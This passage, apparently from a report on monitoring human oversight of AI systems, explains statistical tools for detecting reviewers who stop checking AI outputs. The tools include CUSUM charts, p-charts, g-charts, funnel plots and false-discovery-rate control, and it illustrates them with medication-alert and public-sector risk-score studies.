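A threshold-4 CUSUM detects the fall in 195 cases and the three-sigma p-chart in 940, but this comparison is unfair. The p-chart's lower limit gives a false alarm only once in about 410,000 cases, compared with once in 3,200 for the CUSUM. Matching the false-alarm rates, by moving the p-chart's lower limit or the CUSUM's threshold, changes the result:

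| Cases between false alarms | p-chart signals at (overrides out of 200) | p-chart: cases to detection | CUSUM threshold | CUSUM: cases to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 3,500 | 13 or fewer | 230 | 4.1 | 200 |
| about 12,000 | 11 or fewer | 290 | 5.3 | 270 |
| about 410,000 | 7 or fewer | 940 | 8.8 | 480 |

The p-chart figures assume that the fall starts at the beginning of a month. A change in mid-month usually takes slightly longer to detect.

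The p-chart is slow to detect this particular fall mainly because its three-sigma limit is strict. A team with 200 cases a month that can tolerate a false alarm every year or two would lose little by using a monthly chart with the lower limit raised. The CUSUM's advantage is much larger when false alarms must be very rare.

Neuburger and colleagues found a bigger gap under more conventional settings. With about 14,600 cases between false alarms, a fall from 10% to 5% took 500 cases to detect with a p-chart, 520 with an EWMA and 270 with a CUSUM. Their p-chart used periods of 100 cases, which put the lower three-sigma limit at 1%. After a drop to 5%, the rate in any one period would rarely cross that limit, so detection depended mostly on the chart's extra rules.

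The CUSUM isn't always the fastest chart to detect a change. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* (Inadomi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) simulated urology practices in which the share of patients getting an unnecessary bone scan rose from 5.9% to 11.4%. Each practice saw 26 relevant patients a quarter, and every chart had a 10% chance of a false signal over five years. On average, the EWMA detected the rise in 5.5 quarters, two versions of the CUSUM in 6.7 and 7.2, and the p-chart in 23. Whether the EWMA or the CUSUM is faster therefore seems to depend on their settings and on the change being detected. Both studies found the p-chart slower than the CUSUM.

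Inadomi and colleagues also found the p-chart and the EWMA easier to read, because they show actual rates. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) offers a compromise for surgeons. Its chart plots the running difference between observed and expected complications, and colours the stretches in which a background CUSUM has signalled. A similar chart for AI review could show a manager that a team had made, for example, 34 fewer overrides than expected since March.

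### Allowing for easier and harder cases

A change in case mix can also set off a chart. In the earlier example of routine and risky commands, the override rate fell from 8.4% to 4.8% only because fewer commands were risky. An ordinary CUSUM designed to detect a halving of the odds, with a threshold of 4, would signal after about 300 cases on average.

Steiner and colleagues solve this problem by giving each case its own expected probability, p_t. For override data, p_t is the probability that a reviewer would override that case under baseline conditions. The weight becomes:

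W_t = y_t·ln R − ln(1 − p_t + R·p_t)

The chart is designed to detect a change in the odds of an override by a factor of R, so R = 0.5 means the odds halve. With that setting, accepting a risky command (p_t = 21%) adds 0.111 to the score, while accepting a routine one (p_t = 3%) adds only 0.015. A month of mostly routine commands gives little evidence either way, because people would be expected to accept nearly all of them even if their behaviour hadn't changed.

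The original application used 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. Steiner and colleagues used the first two years, with 2,218 operations and 143 deaths, to model each patient's risk of dying within 30 days. The estimates ranged from 2.5% to 86%. On an unadjusted CUSUM, trainee surgeons appeared to be performing unusually well and one experienced surgeon badly. Both signals disappeared after adjustment for patient risk, because the trainees had received the simpler cases and the experienced surgeon the harder ones. An organisation that sends its most difficult AI outputs to its best reviewers would face the same problem.

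The form of the weights also affects how quickly a chart detects a change. Steiner and colleagues compared a chart that uses log-likelihood weights with a simpler one that adds up the difference between observed and expected deaths. When both were tuned to one false alarm per 9,600 patients, the log-likelihood chart took 215 patients on average to detect a doubling of the odds of death, and the simpler chart took 485. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, also recommend the risk-adjusted CUSUM over a plot of observed minus expected outcomes, and warn that pooling data over time for a funnel plot can delay detection.

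### Where the expected rate comes from

For AI review, a natural way to estimate p_t is a logistic regression on past decisions, using features such as the type of task, the AI's stated confidence and whether a command deletes data. But such a model predicts what past reviewers did, including their mistakes. If they rejected 5% of destructive commands when 20% deserved it, the model would predict 5%, and the chart would treat the same neglect as normal. In surgery, the model predicts deaths, which are bad outcomes regardless of who records them, but an override is only a reviewer's judgement, so the chart judges current reviewers by the standards of those who supplied the baseline.

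The model should use predictors that describe the case and leave out the reviewer's condition. If it includes the hour of the shift or the length of the queue, it will predict fewer overrides when reviewers are tired, and the chart won't register the drop as a change. *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations* includes the year and the quarter among its predictors, to allow for long-term trends and seasons. That may suit a hospital that wants to know whether it has departed from a general trend. In override monitoring, adjusting for the year could hide the slow decline the chart is meant to detect.

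Woodall's *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance* stresses the difference between analysing historical data, to check that a process is stable and estimate its normal level, and monitoring new data against that level. For AI review, an organisation should also check that its reviewers were catching errors during the baseline period, for example by having experts examine a sample of the outputs those reviewers accepted. If the reviewers were already missing many errors, a flat chart does not show that oversight is working.

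### A test on newborn babies' health

*The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) gives a worked example using Apgar scores from Southmead Hospital in Bristol. These scores rate a newborn's condition from 0 to 10, and the event monitored was a score below 7 five minutes after birth. The rate of low scores fell from 0.86% to 0.44% after the hospital introduced emergency training in 2000, and the researchers wanted a chart that would show if it rose again.

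They took the baseline from 15,055 births in 2001–2004 and replayed the 4,028 eligible births of 2005 in order. They tried to model each birth's risk, but the model explained almost none of the variation (R² = 0.009), and the only significant predictor was whether the mother had given birth before. They therefore ran separate charts for first-time mothers (baseline 0.60%) and other mothers (0.29%). An organisation without a good model of override risk could likewise run a separate chart for each of a few types of case, although each chart would then have less data.

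Each chart combined two CUSUMs, one to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score and the other to detect a halving. The researchers set the thresholds at only 1 and −1 because they preferred false alarms to missed deterioration. For first-time mothers, the upward CUSUM would give a false alarm every 1,730 births on average and the downward one every 1,030. Because the false-alarm rates add, the pair would give one about every 650 births.

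The upward charts signalled four times in 2005, at births 755 and 1,387 among first-time mothers and at births 393 and 811 among other mothers. The whole year had 27 low scores, about ten more than expected from the baseline. Chance alone would produce 27 or more in about one year in 40.

Single signals in this study are weaker evidence. With thresholds this low, the two upward charts together would be expected to give between one and two false alarms in a year of that size. The whole analysis was retrospective, so nobody had acted on the signals, yet the rate still fell back after the second signal in each group, to 0.52% and 0.24%. If the hospital had responded at the time, it might have credited its response for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

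A two-sided chart also makes sense for AI review, because a rise in overrides may mean that the AI is failing. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants overrode 58% of outputs in the last block, when the AI was always wrong. If the baseline were 20%, a CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 40% would increase by about 0.28 per decision on average and reach a threshold of 4 in about 15 decisions. Pooling data from all 48 participants would provide that many decisions almost at once. A chart for one participant would increase by only about 2.8 on average over the block's ten cases, so it would often miss the failure.

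### When overrides are rare

A monthly chart can't detect a drop in a very low override rate unless each month has many cases. At the 3% that Anthropic reports for permission prompts in Claude Code, the lower three-sigma limit is above zero only if a month has more than 291 cases. Otherwise, even a month with no overrides wouldn't count as a signal.

For low rates, Benneyan (2008) suggests recording the number of cases or the amount of time between events. A g-chart plots the number of cases. In an anaesthesia example from *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures*, about 2.5% of cases failed to meet a standard. Trends over the year appeared on the g-chart but not on a monthly p-chart of the same data.

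At a 3% override rate, reviewers accept about 32 outputs between overrides on average, and a longer gap suggests a falling rate. Three-sigma limits work poorly for these gaps because long gaps are fairly common by chance. The upper limit would be about 131 acceptances. Nearly 2% of gaps would exceed it even if the override rate hadn't changed, so the chart would give a false alarm roughly every 1,800 cases. Neuburger and colleagues widened the limits to between four and eight sigma to match the other charts' false-alarm rates. With the wider limits, the g-chart needed 690 cases to detect a fall from 10% to 5%, while the CUSUM needed 270.

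Another weakness of the g-chart is that it adds a point only when an override happens, so a reviewer who stops overriding altogether never produces another point. A manager who uses one should also watch the number of acceptances since the last override. A CUSUM avoids this problem because its score rises with every acceptance.

### Decisions that are not independent

All of these calculations treat each decision as a separate piece of evidence. But an AI agent may ask a developer to approve 20 similar commands in one session, and a developer who approves the first will probably approve the rest.

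Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where m is the number of cases in a group and ρ is the correlation between decisions within it. The surgical study that adjusted for year and quarter applied this kind of correction to patients from the same hospital. With groups of 20 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so 200 decisions carry as much information as 69 independent ones. A monthly chart that ignored this would set its three-sigma limits at about 1.8 true standard errors, and would signal a false fall in a few per cent of months instead of 0.05%.

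An organisation can widen the limits accordingly or treat each session as one unit. The second option works only if reviewers judge each session as a whole; otherwise it loses information about individual commands.

### Resetting the baseline after an AI update

A new version of the AI may make fewer errors, and the old override rate would then be the wrong comparison. The team can restart the chart with a new baseline, but estimating one accurately takes a lot of data. With 200 decisions, the standard error of a 10% override rate is 2.1 percentage points. If the true rate is 10% but the estimate is 12%, a CUSUM with a threshold of 4, set to detect a halving of the rate, gives a false alarm about every 760 cases instead of every 3,200. If the estimate is 8%, a real fall to 5% takes about twice as long to detect. Using 1,000 decisions reduces the standard error to 0.9 points, but the team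 has no reliable chart while it collects them.

Frequent resets can also hide a gradual decline. If an organisation updates its AI every month and resets the baseline each time, the override rate could fall from 10% to 8%, then 6.5%, then 5%, without any single step triggering a signal. A second chart that keeps the original baseline would show the whole decline. But the override rate would also fall if each version of the AI were better than the last, so the organisation would need to check a sample of accepted outputs before treating the lower rate as normal.

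## How can reviewers, teams and sites be compared fairly?

Ranking reviewers by override rate to find the ones who have stopped checking may reflect little except luck. Suppose 20 reviewers each handle 50 cases in a month and all have the same underlying override rate of 8%. There is an 82% chance that at least one of them will override 2% of cases or fewer, and an 88% chance that at least one will override 14% or more. A manager could easily see a sevenfold difference between reviewers whose underlying rates are the same.

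More data would reduce the role of luck, but the override rate would still be a poor measure of skill. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large US city who could override an algorithm's advice to release or detain a defendant. It compared how often the defendants each judge released missed court or were arrested again with how often this would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, at the same release rate. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than random choice. Yet the skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar observable characteristics, so ranking judges by override rate would not have separated the two groups.

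An unusual override rate is therefore only a reason to look at someone's work. The statistical task is to decide which rates are unusual.

### The funnel plot

A funnel plot shows each reviewer as a point, with the number of cases on the horizontal axis and the override rate on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the expected rate, p₀. The limits on either side of it narrow as the number of cases grows, which gives the plot its shape:

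limits = p₀ ± z·√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

This is the p-chart formula with reviewers in place of months. Three-sigma limits use z = 3. Health services often draw 95% limits (z = 1.96) and 99.8% limits (z = 3.09). The statistician David Spiegelhalter set out the method in a 2005 paper. It has become the standard way to compare clinical outcomes in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), according to the University of Cambridge's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*.

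With an average override rate of 8%, the three-sigma limits for a reviewer with 400 cases are 3.9% and 12.1%. A reviewer with no overrides in 400 cases is far below the lower limit. If their true rate were 8%, the probability of this result would be about three in a thousand trillion. Having no overrides in 50 cases is unremarkable by comparison, with a probability of about 1.5%. Among 200 reviewers with 50 cases each, about three would have none by chance.

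The formula relies on a normal approximation, which works badly when the expected number of overrides is small. At 50 cases, the upper limit is 19.5%, so ten overrides would exceed it. About one reviewer in 180 would reach ten or more by chance, four times as many as a three-sigma limit should flag. The lower limit stays below zero until a reviewer has 104 cases, so before then it cannot flag a reviewer who never overrides, even though the probability of going 83 cases without an override is already below one in 1,000.

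Exact limits, calculated from the binomial distribution, avoid these errors. But overrides come in whole numbers, so no limit gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.1%. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, deal with this by interpolating between neighbouring counts. Manktelow and Seaton (2012), in *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits*, examine three ways of interpolating. An organisation should choose its method before it looks at the results, because a reviewer close to the limit may be inside or outside it depending on the method.

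A point inside the limits doesn't show that a reviewer is doing well. Someone whose true override rate is 4%, half the average, has less than a 10% chance of falling below the lower limit after 200 cases, just under 50% after 400, and about 99% after 1,000. Over 17 reviews, the median in Yu and colleagues' study of code reviewers, someone with a true rate of 8% would have no overrides about a quarter of the time.

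Plotting teams or sites gives more cases per point but can hide a change in one reviewer's behaviour. If one of ten reviewers stops overriding, the team's rate falls from 8% to 7.2%. With 4,000 cases, the team's lower limit is 6.7%, so the team still looks normal. A plot of individual reviewers, with 400 cases each, would show the problem at once.

### When too many points fall outside the limits

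Funnel plots of real data often have far more outliers than chance would produce. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a guide to a software package, plots patients' length of stay at 54 Arizona hospitals, 25 of which fall outside the 99% limits. This excess variation is called overdispersion.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues list several causes, all of which probably have counterparts in AI review. Some reviewers may get cases that are harder in ways the log doesn't record. One site's policy may be to reject any command that lacks a written justification. When reviewers handle tens of thousands of cases each, the differences between them may be statistically clear but too small to matter. Or some reviewers may really have stopped checking.

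Statisticians have two main ways of widening the limits. The multiplicative correction multiplies the variance by a factor φ:

limits = p₀ ± z·√(φ·p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

To estimate φ, an analyst expresses each reviewer's distance from the centre line in standard errors, squares it, and takes the average. If only chance is at work, the result is about 1. The additive correction assumes instead that reviewers' true rates vary around p₀ with a standard deviation τ, and adds this variance to the variance due to chance:

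limits = p₀ ± z·√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n + τ²)

A factor of 4 doubles the width of the funnel. The table compares it with an additive correction that has the same effect at 400 cases (τ = 2.35 percentage points):

| Cases | No correction | Variance multiplied by 4 | Between-reviewer variance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–19.5% | 0–31.0% | 0–21.5% |
| 400 | 3.9–12.1% | 0–16.1% | 0–16.1% |
| 4,000 | 6.7–9.3% | 5.4–10.6% | 0.8–15.2% |

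A reviewer who overrides 3% of 400 cases falls outside the original limits but inside both sets of corrected limits. The same is true of a reviewer who overrides none, because the corrected lower limits are slightly below zero. Under the additive correction, a 2% override rate would stay within the limits however many cases the reviewer handled.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend the additive version because real funnels often stop narrowing for large institutions. The choice can change which institutions fall outside the limits. They plotted deaths after emergency admission at 168 English hospital trusts in one quarter of 2006, including Mid Staffordshire, whose poor care later led to a public inquiry. Of the two corrected funnels, only the additive one left Mid Staffordshire outside the 99.8% limits. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring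 of institutional or clinician performance*, applied several methods to 88 hospitals that perform a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. The methods that allowed for overdispersion gave similar results overall, but only two of the seven outliers they found were identified by every method.

### When the correction hides a real problem

Careless reviewers can widen the limits enough to escape detection. Suppose the override rates of 18 out of 20 reviewers vary only by chance around 8%, while the other two reviewers see 400 cases each and override none. Both are 5.9 standard errors below the centre line, and they alone raise φ from about 1 to 4.4. This makes the limits more than twice as wide, so both reviewers fall inside them.

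The usual protection is Winsorizing, which replaces the most extreme values, often the top and bottom 10%, with less extreme ones before estimating the factor φ. In this example, it would replace the two reviewers' scores with that of the next lowest colleague, so φ would return to about 1 and both reviewers would fall outside the limits again. But if five of the 20 had stopped overriding, the next lowest colleague would be another reviewer who had stopped, so φ would be about 9 and all five would fall inside the limits.

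Data from Dutch intensive care units suggest that control limits can hide lasting differences. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, analysed 759,498 admissions to 88 units between 2013 and 2023. Only four of the 877 yearly results were above the upper 99.8% limit after the researchers had widened it for overdispersion. They then calculated how much a patient's odds of death would typically differ between two randomly chosen units. The median difference was about 20% among results inside the widened limits and about 13% among those inside the ordinary 95% limits, and some units were on the high side year after year. Imperfect adjustment for how ill patients were could explain part of this, and the researchers don't treat a persistently high rate as proof of poor care. They recommend showing each unit's results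 over several years alongside the funnel plot. The equivalent for AI review would be to look for reviewers who are slightly below the funnel plot's centre line every quarter.

A correction makes sense when the extra variation comes from causes unrelated to how carefully people check, so the analyst has to look for those causes first. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* treats correction as a last resort, after a search for missing explanatory variables. With override data, a manager could read a sample of cases from reviewers with unusually high and low override rates before widening the funnel's limits. If the reviewers with low rates accepted obvious errors, the variation reflects poor checking, which the monitoring is meant to detect.

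The same difficulty affects charts over time. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives 20 weeks of data on English emergency departments, which saw roughly 95% of patients within four hours. With around 280,000 patients a week, the three-sigma limits of a p-chart are only 0.12 percentage points either side of the average, and most weeks fall outside them. The statistician David Laney's p′-chart multiplies the width of the limits by a factor based on how much successive points differ. Here the factor is about 11, which brings every week inside the limits. An organisation that logs thousands of AI decisions a day would probably need something similar. But in *Overdispersion in health care performance data*, Mohammed and Laney warn against adjusting data without investigating why they vary so much.

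### Allowing for different cases

When override rates differ, case mix is often the first cause to investigate. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that doctors in one emergency department dismissed 57% of medication warnings for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. A doctor who mostly treated minor complaints would look more dismissive than colleagues with sicker patients, even if they all responded to each type of patient in the same way.

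The standard adjustment compares observed with expected overrides. The expected number, E, is the sum of the same case-by-case probabilities that a risk-adjusted CUSUM uses. The funnel plot then shows the observed number divided by E, with a centre line at 1.

The earlier example of routine and risky commands shows what this can change. Typical reviewers override 3% of routine commands and 21% of risky ones. Reviewers A and B treat routine commands like everyone else but override only 10.5% of risky ones, half the usual rate:

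| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine commands reviewed | 360 | 160 |
| Risky commands reviewed | 40 | 240 |
| Observed overrides | 15 | 30 |
| Override rate | 3.75% | 7.5% |
| Expected overrides | 19.2 | 55.2 |
| Observed divided by expected | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Three-sigma limits for this ratio | 0.35–1.65 | 0.64–1.36 |

On an unadjusted funnel plot with a centre line of 8%, reviewer A is just below the lower limit and reviewer B looks normal. After adjustment, reviewer B is clearly outside the limits and reviewer A is inside. The adjusted plot is more useful, since reviewer B let through far more risky commands that others would have stopped. But their adjusted ratios differ even though A and B behave identically, because risky commands make up more of B's work. For this reason, van der Willik, van Zwet and colleagues (2020), in *Funnel plots of patient-reported outcomes to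 evaluate health-care quality*, warn against comparing hospitals' adjusted results directly with each other. Each ratio compares a hospital with the reference standard for its own patients, so ranking the ratios would have the same faults as a league table.

The model should leave out reviewers' seniority, as it leaves out their fatigue. In the emergency department, trainee doctors dismissed 64% of warnings and senior faculty 56%, and adjusting for seniority would hide that gap.

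Random assignment is a simpler solution where the work permits it. The bail judges received their cases more or less at random, so they could be compared without measuring every relevant difference between defendants. An organisation could randomly assign as little as a fifth of its review queue, base the comparison on that part, and send the rest to whoever has the right expertise.

### Testing hundreds of reviewers at once

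If 300 reviewers differed only by chance, about 15 would fall outside 95% limits in each comparison. About one would fall outside three-sigma limits, or ten a year if the organisation repeated the comparison monthly. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a system that monitored over 200,000 indicators of excess deaths, where even a one-in-1,000 limit would give about 200 false alarms per round. They also discuss HealthGrades, an American company that gave hospitals one star or five stars if they fell outside 90% limits. About 10% to 15% of hospitals received each rating, but chance alone would account for 5%, so between a third and a half of these ratings were probably false.

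One solution is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged reviewers who are false alarms. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the usual procedure in 1995. The analyst calculates a p-value for each reviewer, which is the probability of a rate at least as unusual as theirs if the reviewer were typical, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the false discovery rate to 10% among 300 reviewers, the analyst compares the smallest p-value with 0.1 × 1/300, the next with 0.1 × 2/300, and so on. The procedure flags everyone up to the last p-value below its threshold. If the smallest five were 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0.0015, and all later ones were above their thresholds, it would flag five people.

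A stricter threshold for flagging people limits wasted investigations and unfair suspicion, which matters because being compared can affect how staff behave. It also makes real problems harder to detect. A manager can accept more false alarms if a flag only means that a colleague reads 20 of the person's accepted cases than if it means a disciplinary meeting.

### When everyone has stopped checking

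The funnel plot's most serious weakness is that its centre line is usually the group's own average. If all the reviewers stop checking carefully and their override rates fall from 8% to 2%, the centre line also falls to 2% and nobody is an outlier. If one reviewer kept checking carefully and still overrode 8% of 400 cases, the chart would flag that reviewer, because 8% is far above the new upper limit of 4.1%. Adjusting for case mix doesn't help if the analyst keeps re-estimating the expected overrides from recent decisions, because the group's observed and expected totals will always match.

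A standard set independently of current results would reveal the shared decline. If the centre line were fixed at 8%, almost all reviewers with a true rate of 2% would fall below the 3.9% limit after 400 cases. The standard could come from a baseline that experts have checked, as for a control chart, but the baseline should cover more than one short period. The NHS found this when it based each hospital trust's target for reducing infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, on the trust's count in a single year. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe how Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases in one year and 23 in the next, which became its baseline. It had 40, 41 and 38 cases in the following three years and missed its target each time, partly because its baseline year had been unusually good.

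An external standard can also expose reviewers whom an overdispersion correction has hidden. Jones and Spiegelhalter, in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, distinguish outliers, which don't fit the normal spread between providers, from extremes, which may fit it but are still beyond some threshold that matters. To look for extremes, an analyst first estimates each reviewer's true rate by combining their own rate, y, with the average:

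estimated rate = w·y + (1 − w)·p₀, where w = τ²/(τ² + p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The weight w grows with the number of cases. With an average of 8% and τ of 2.35 percentage points, the estimated override rate is 5.8% for a reviewer with no overrides in 50 cases and 2% for one with none in 400. If the organisation's minimum acceptable rate is 4%, the probability that the true rate is below it is about 18% for the reviewer with 50 cases and 96% for the one with 400. These figures are rough because the normal approximation is weak near zero, but the reviewer with 400 cases is almost certainly below the minimum, even though they are inside the widened funnel.

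An AI update can make the standard out of date, just as it can a control chart's baseline. The careful reviewers in the earlier example overrode 10.7% of outputs before the AI improved and 4.5% afterwards. With a standard of 10.7%, the lower limit at 400 cases is 6.1%, so most of these reviewers would fall below it after the update. The group's own average would fall automatically as the AI improved, but it would also fall if the whole workforce became careless. An organisation could recalculate the standard after each update by having experts estimate the new error rate from a sample of outputs.

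It could instead apply the standard to the catch rate, by plotting the share of planted errors that each reviewer overrides. A required catch rate of 80% doesn't need to change just because the AI makes fewer errors, although it may need to if the remaining errors are harder to spot. The drawback is that each reviewer sees few planted errors. With 20 per reviewer, the lower three-sigma limit is 53%, so someone could miss nine and still be inside the funnel.

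## What have override records from working systems shown?

Hospitals have some of the largest records of people overriding software. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software compares it with the patient's allergies, test results and other drugs, and shows a warning if it finds a conflict. The systems described here follow fixed rules instead of learning from data, but the doctor, like someone reviewing an AI, can either act on the output or override it. As with other warnings, the concern is a rise in overrides.

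### Why doctors dismiss most medication alerts

A high override rate does not by itself show that oversight is failing. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors checked overridden alerts against patients' charts and published guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

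Two of the studies, done in intensive care units in 2016 and 2017, found similar override rates but very different shares of appropriate overrides. In one, doctors overrode about 87% of warnings about drug interactions, and none of those overrides was judged appropriate. In the other, doctors overrode 92%, and 82% of those overrides were judged appropriate. The override rates alone could not have predicted this difference. Part of it may come from the judging, because each research team set its own criteria. Assessors could also accept a reason such as "will monitor", which describes what the doctor meant to do later.

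Many overrides are correct because many alerts are useless. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) found that doctors at two hospitals in Riyadh overrode 95.2% of 4,446,730 alerts between June 2015 and December 2017. Almost 80% of the alerts warned that a patient was already getting the same drug. To prescribe 9 milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, a doctor has to combine tablets of different strengths, which can trigger several of these warnings. For inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered.

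Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of the overridden alerts and judged 244 of the overrides (79%) appropriate. They also found that 61 of the alerts should not have appeared under the software's own rules. This was true of 14 of the 36 dose warnings in the sample, compared with 2 of the 37 drug-interaction warnings. Doctors overrode 98% of dose warnings and 97% of interaction warnings, so the hospitals couldn't have worked out from these rates which type needed repair. The pharmacists found out by reading a few dozen alerts of each type.

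Most of the reasons doctors recorded did not explain the override. After overriding an alert, doctors had to pick a reason from a menu. They chose "no overridden reason selected" in 38% of cases and "physician approved override" in another 43%. They typed their own reason for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC".

### What a high share of correct overrides can hide

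Because the pharmacists checked only overrides, the 79% doesn't show how often doctors acted on the warnings that deserved it.

The published numbers do allow a lower limit on f, here the share of correct warnings that doctors dismiss. Let r be the override rate and q the share of overrides that were appropriate. Doctors then wrongly dismissed a share r(1 − q) of all alerts. They accepted a share 1 − r, and at best every one of those was correct. Therefore:

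f ≥ r(1 − q) / [r(1 − q) + (1 − r)]

If some of the accepted alerts were wrong, f is higher still. The limit for five types of alert in Riyadh is:

| Type of alert | Override rate | Sampled overrides judged appropriate | Correct warnings dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 97% | 84% | at least 85% |
| Dose range | 98% | 89% | at least 83% |
| Drug allergy | 91% | 62% | at least 80% |
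| Duplicate drug | 95% | 86% | at least 71% |
| New drug allergy | 49% | 43% | at least 36% |

Alsaidan and colleagues single out the two allergy alerts as the ones doctors most often overrode inappropriately. That finding covers only the alerts doctors overrode. Doctors accepted about half of the new-allergy warnings, so they may have responded to these better than to any other type in the table.

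The pharmacists sampled similar numbers of most alert types, although duplicate warnings were far more common. Weighting each type by its number of overrides raises the share of overrides judged appropriate from 79% to about 87%. Even so, doctors would have dismissed at least 73% of the warnings that deserved attention. The samples are small, so these limits are rough. For duplicate warnings, the true appropriate share could plausibly be as high as 94%, but doctors would still have dismissed at least half of the correct ones.

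Both explanations of a high override rate were therefore probably true in Riyadh. Most alerts should have been dismissed, but doctors also dismissed most of those that shouldn't have been. Some of the wrongly dismissed alerts may have been trivial, since a duplicate prescription is often harmless. But all five studies in the review by Poly and colleagues that looked at harm reported more adverse drug effects from inappropriate overrides.

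### A rise after one year in Seoul

A hospital in Seoul introduced a new records system in 2016 that shows medication warnings as a line of text below the prescription instead of in a pop-up window. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tracked how 993 doctors responded to 2,706,395 alerts over the next 18 months. The doctors overrode 61.9% of alerts overall, and the trend turned upwards at month 12. In the last six months, the average doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher than in the first twelve.

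A control chart would have detected the rise easily, but explaining it is harder. With about 150,000 alerts a month, the three-sigma limits of a monthly p-chart would be only 0.4 percentage points either side of the average.

The researchers suggest that after a year of use, doctors may have grown familiar with the system and tired of its alerts. Consistent with this, the rise was larger among trainees and junior specialists than among professors, and larger among doctors who received more alerts. Staff turnover can't explain the rise, because the study included only doctors who wrote prescriptions in all 18 months.

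However, the number of alerts also rose after the first year, which suggests that the prescriptions or the alert rules had changed, and not only the doctors' behaviour. A supplier updated the alert database every month. Cha and colleagues know of no major change to the rules but don't exclude one. The rise appeared across departments, job grades and alert types, which fits a common cause such as a database update, but doctors who all started using a system in the same month could also tire of it together. Nobody checked whether the overrides were appropriate, so the study can't show whether patients became less safe.

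The study also can't show that the redesign reduced overrides. The researchers describe 61.9% as low compared with rates of 49% to 94% in earlier reports, and think the less intrusive design may be responsible, but they have no figures from the hospital's old system. They also count overrides differently from many hospitals. Doctors in Riyadh had to respond to an alert before continuing, while those in Seoul could ignore it. The Seoul researchers counted an override whenever the prescription stayed the same, so a doctor who never noticed the warning would count as having overridden it.

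### Risk scores in public services

In public services, the software usually proposes a classification and an official can change it, so the worry is that officials will override it too rarely. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to training and other support. About a third were in the group excluded from most programmes. They couldn't appeal, so a counsellor's override was their main protection against a mistake.

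Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites ministry data showing that counsellors changed the group assigned by the software in only 0.58% of cases. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed it at least once. A counsellor who handled 117 people and had a 0.58% chance of changing each result would have a 49% chance of making at least one change. The share of staff who have ever overridden the software grows with the number of cases they handle, even if nobody becomes more willing to object, so it is a poor measure of how closely they check the results.

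The process also discouraged overriding. The counsellor had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the screen displayed a reminder that the system recorded all changes. Interviews were short, averaging 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. A low override rate under these conditions might reflect agreement, haste or a wish to avoid trouble.

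The log also left out much of what the counsellors decided. The software filled in eight of the 24 questions from existing records, and counsellors chose the answers to the other 16, often after interpreting a vague reply. One question asked what made it hard for the person to find work, but the list of answers didn't include homelessness, so some counsellors picked the nearest option, such as "too much competition". One office made sure that homeless people ended up in the third group whatever their score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, likewise found that counsellors who were critical of the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it. An override log doesn't record this kind of control because it happens before the output appears. Such control may not be good oversight, since the office's rule for homeless people was stricter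 than the algorithm.

Poland's ministry had tuned the scoring so that about 60% of people would fall into the middle group and 20% into each of the other two. There was no independent standard for which group was right for a person, so nobody could calculate how often the AI was wrong or what share of its errors reviewers caught.

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again, and police use the estimate to decide how much protection she gets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that the risk level stayed unchanged 95% of the time, citing research from 2014. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also attributes the 95% to a 2014 study. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports a New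 York Times finding that police accepted the scores about 95% of the time. At least two of these accounts seem to rest on the same 2014 study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

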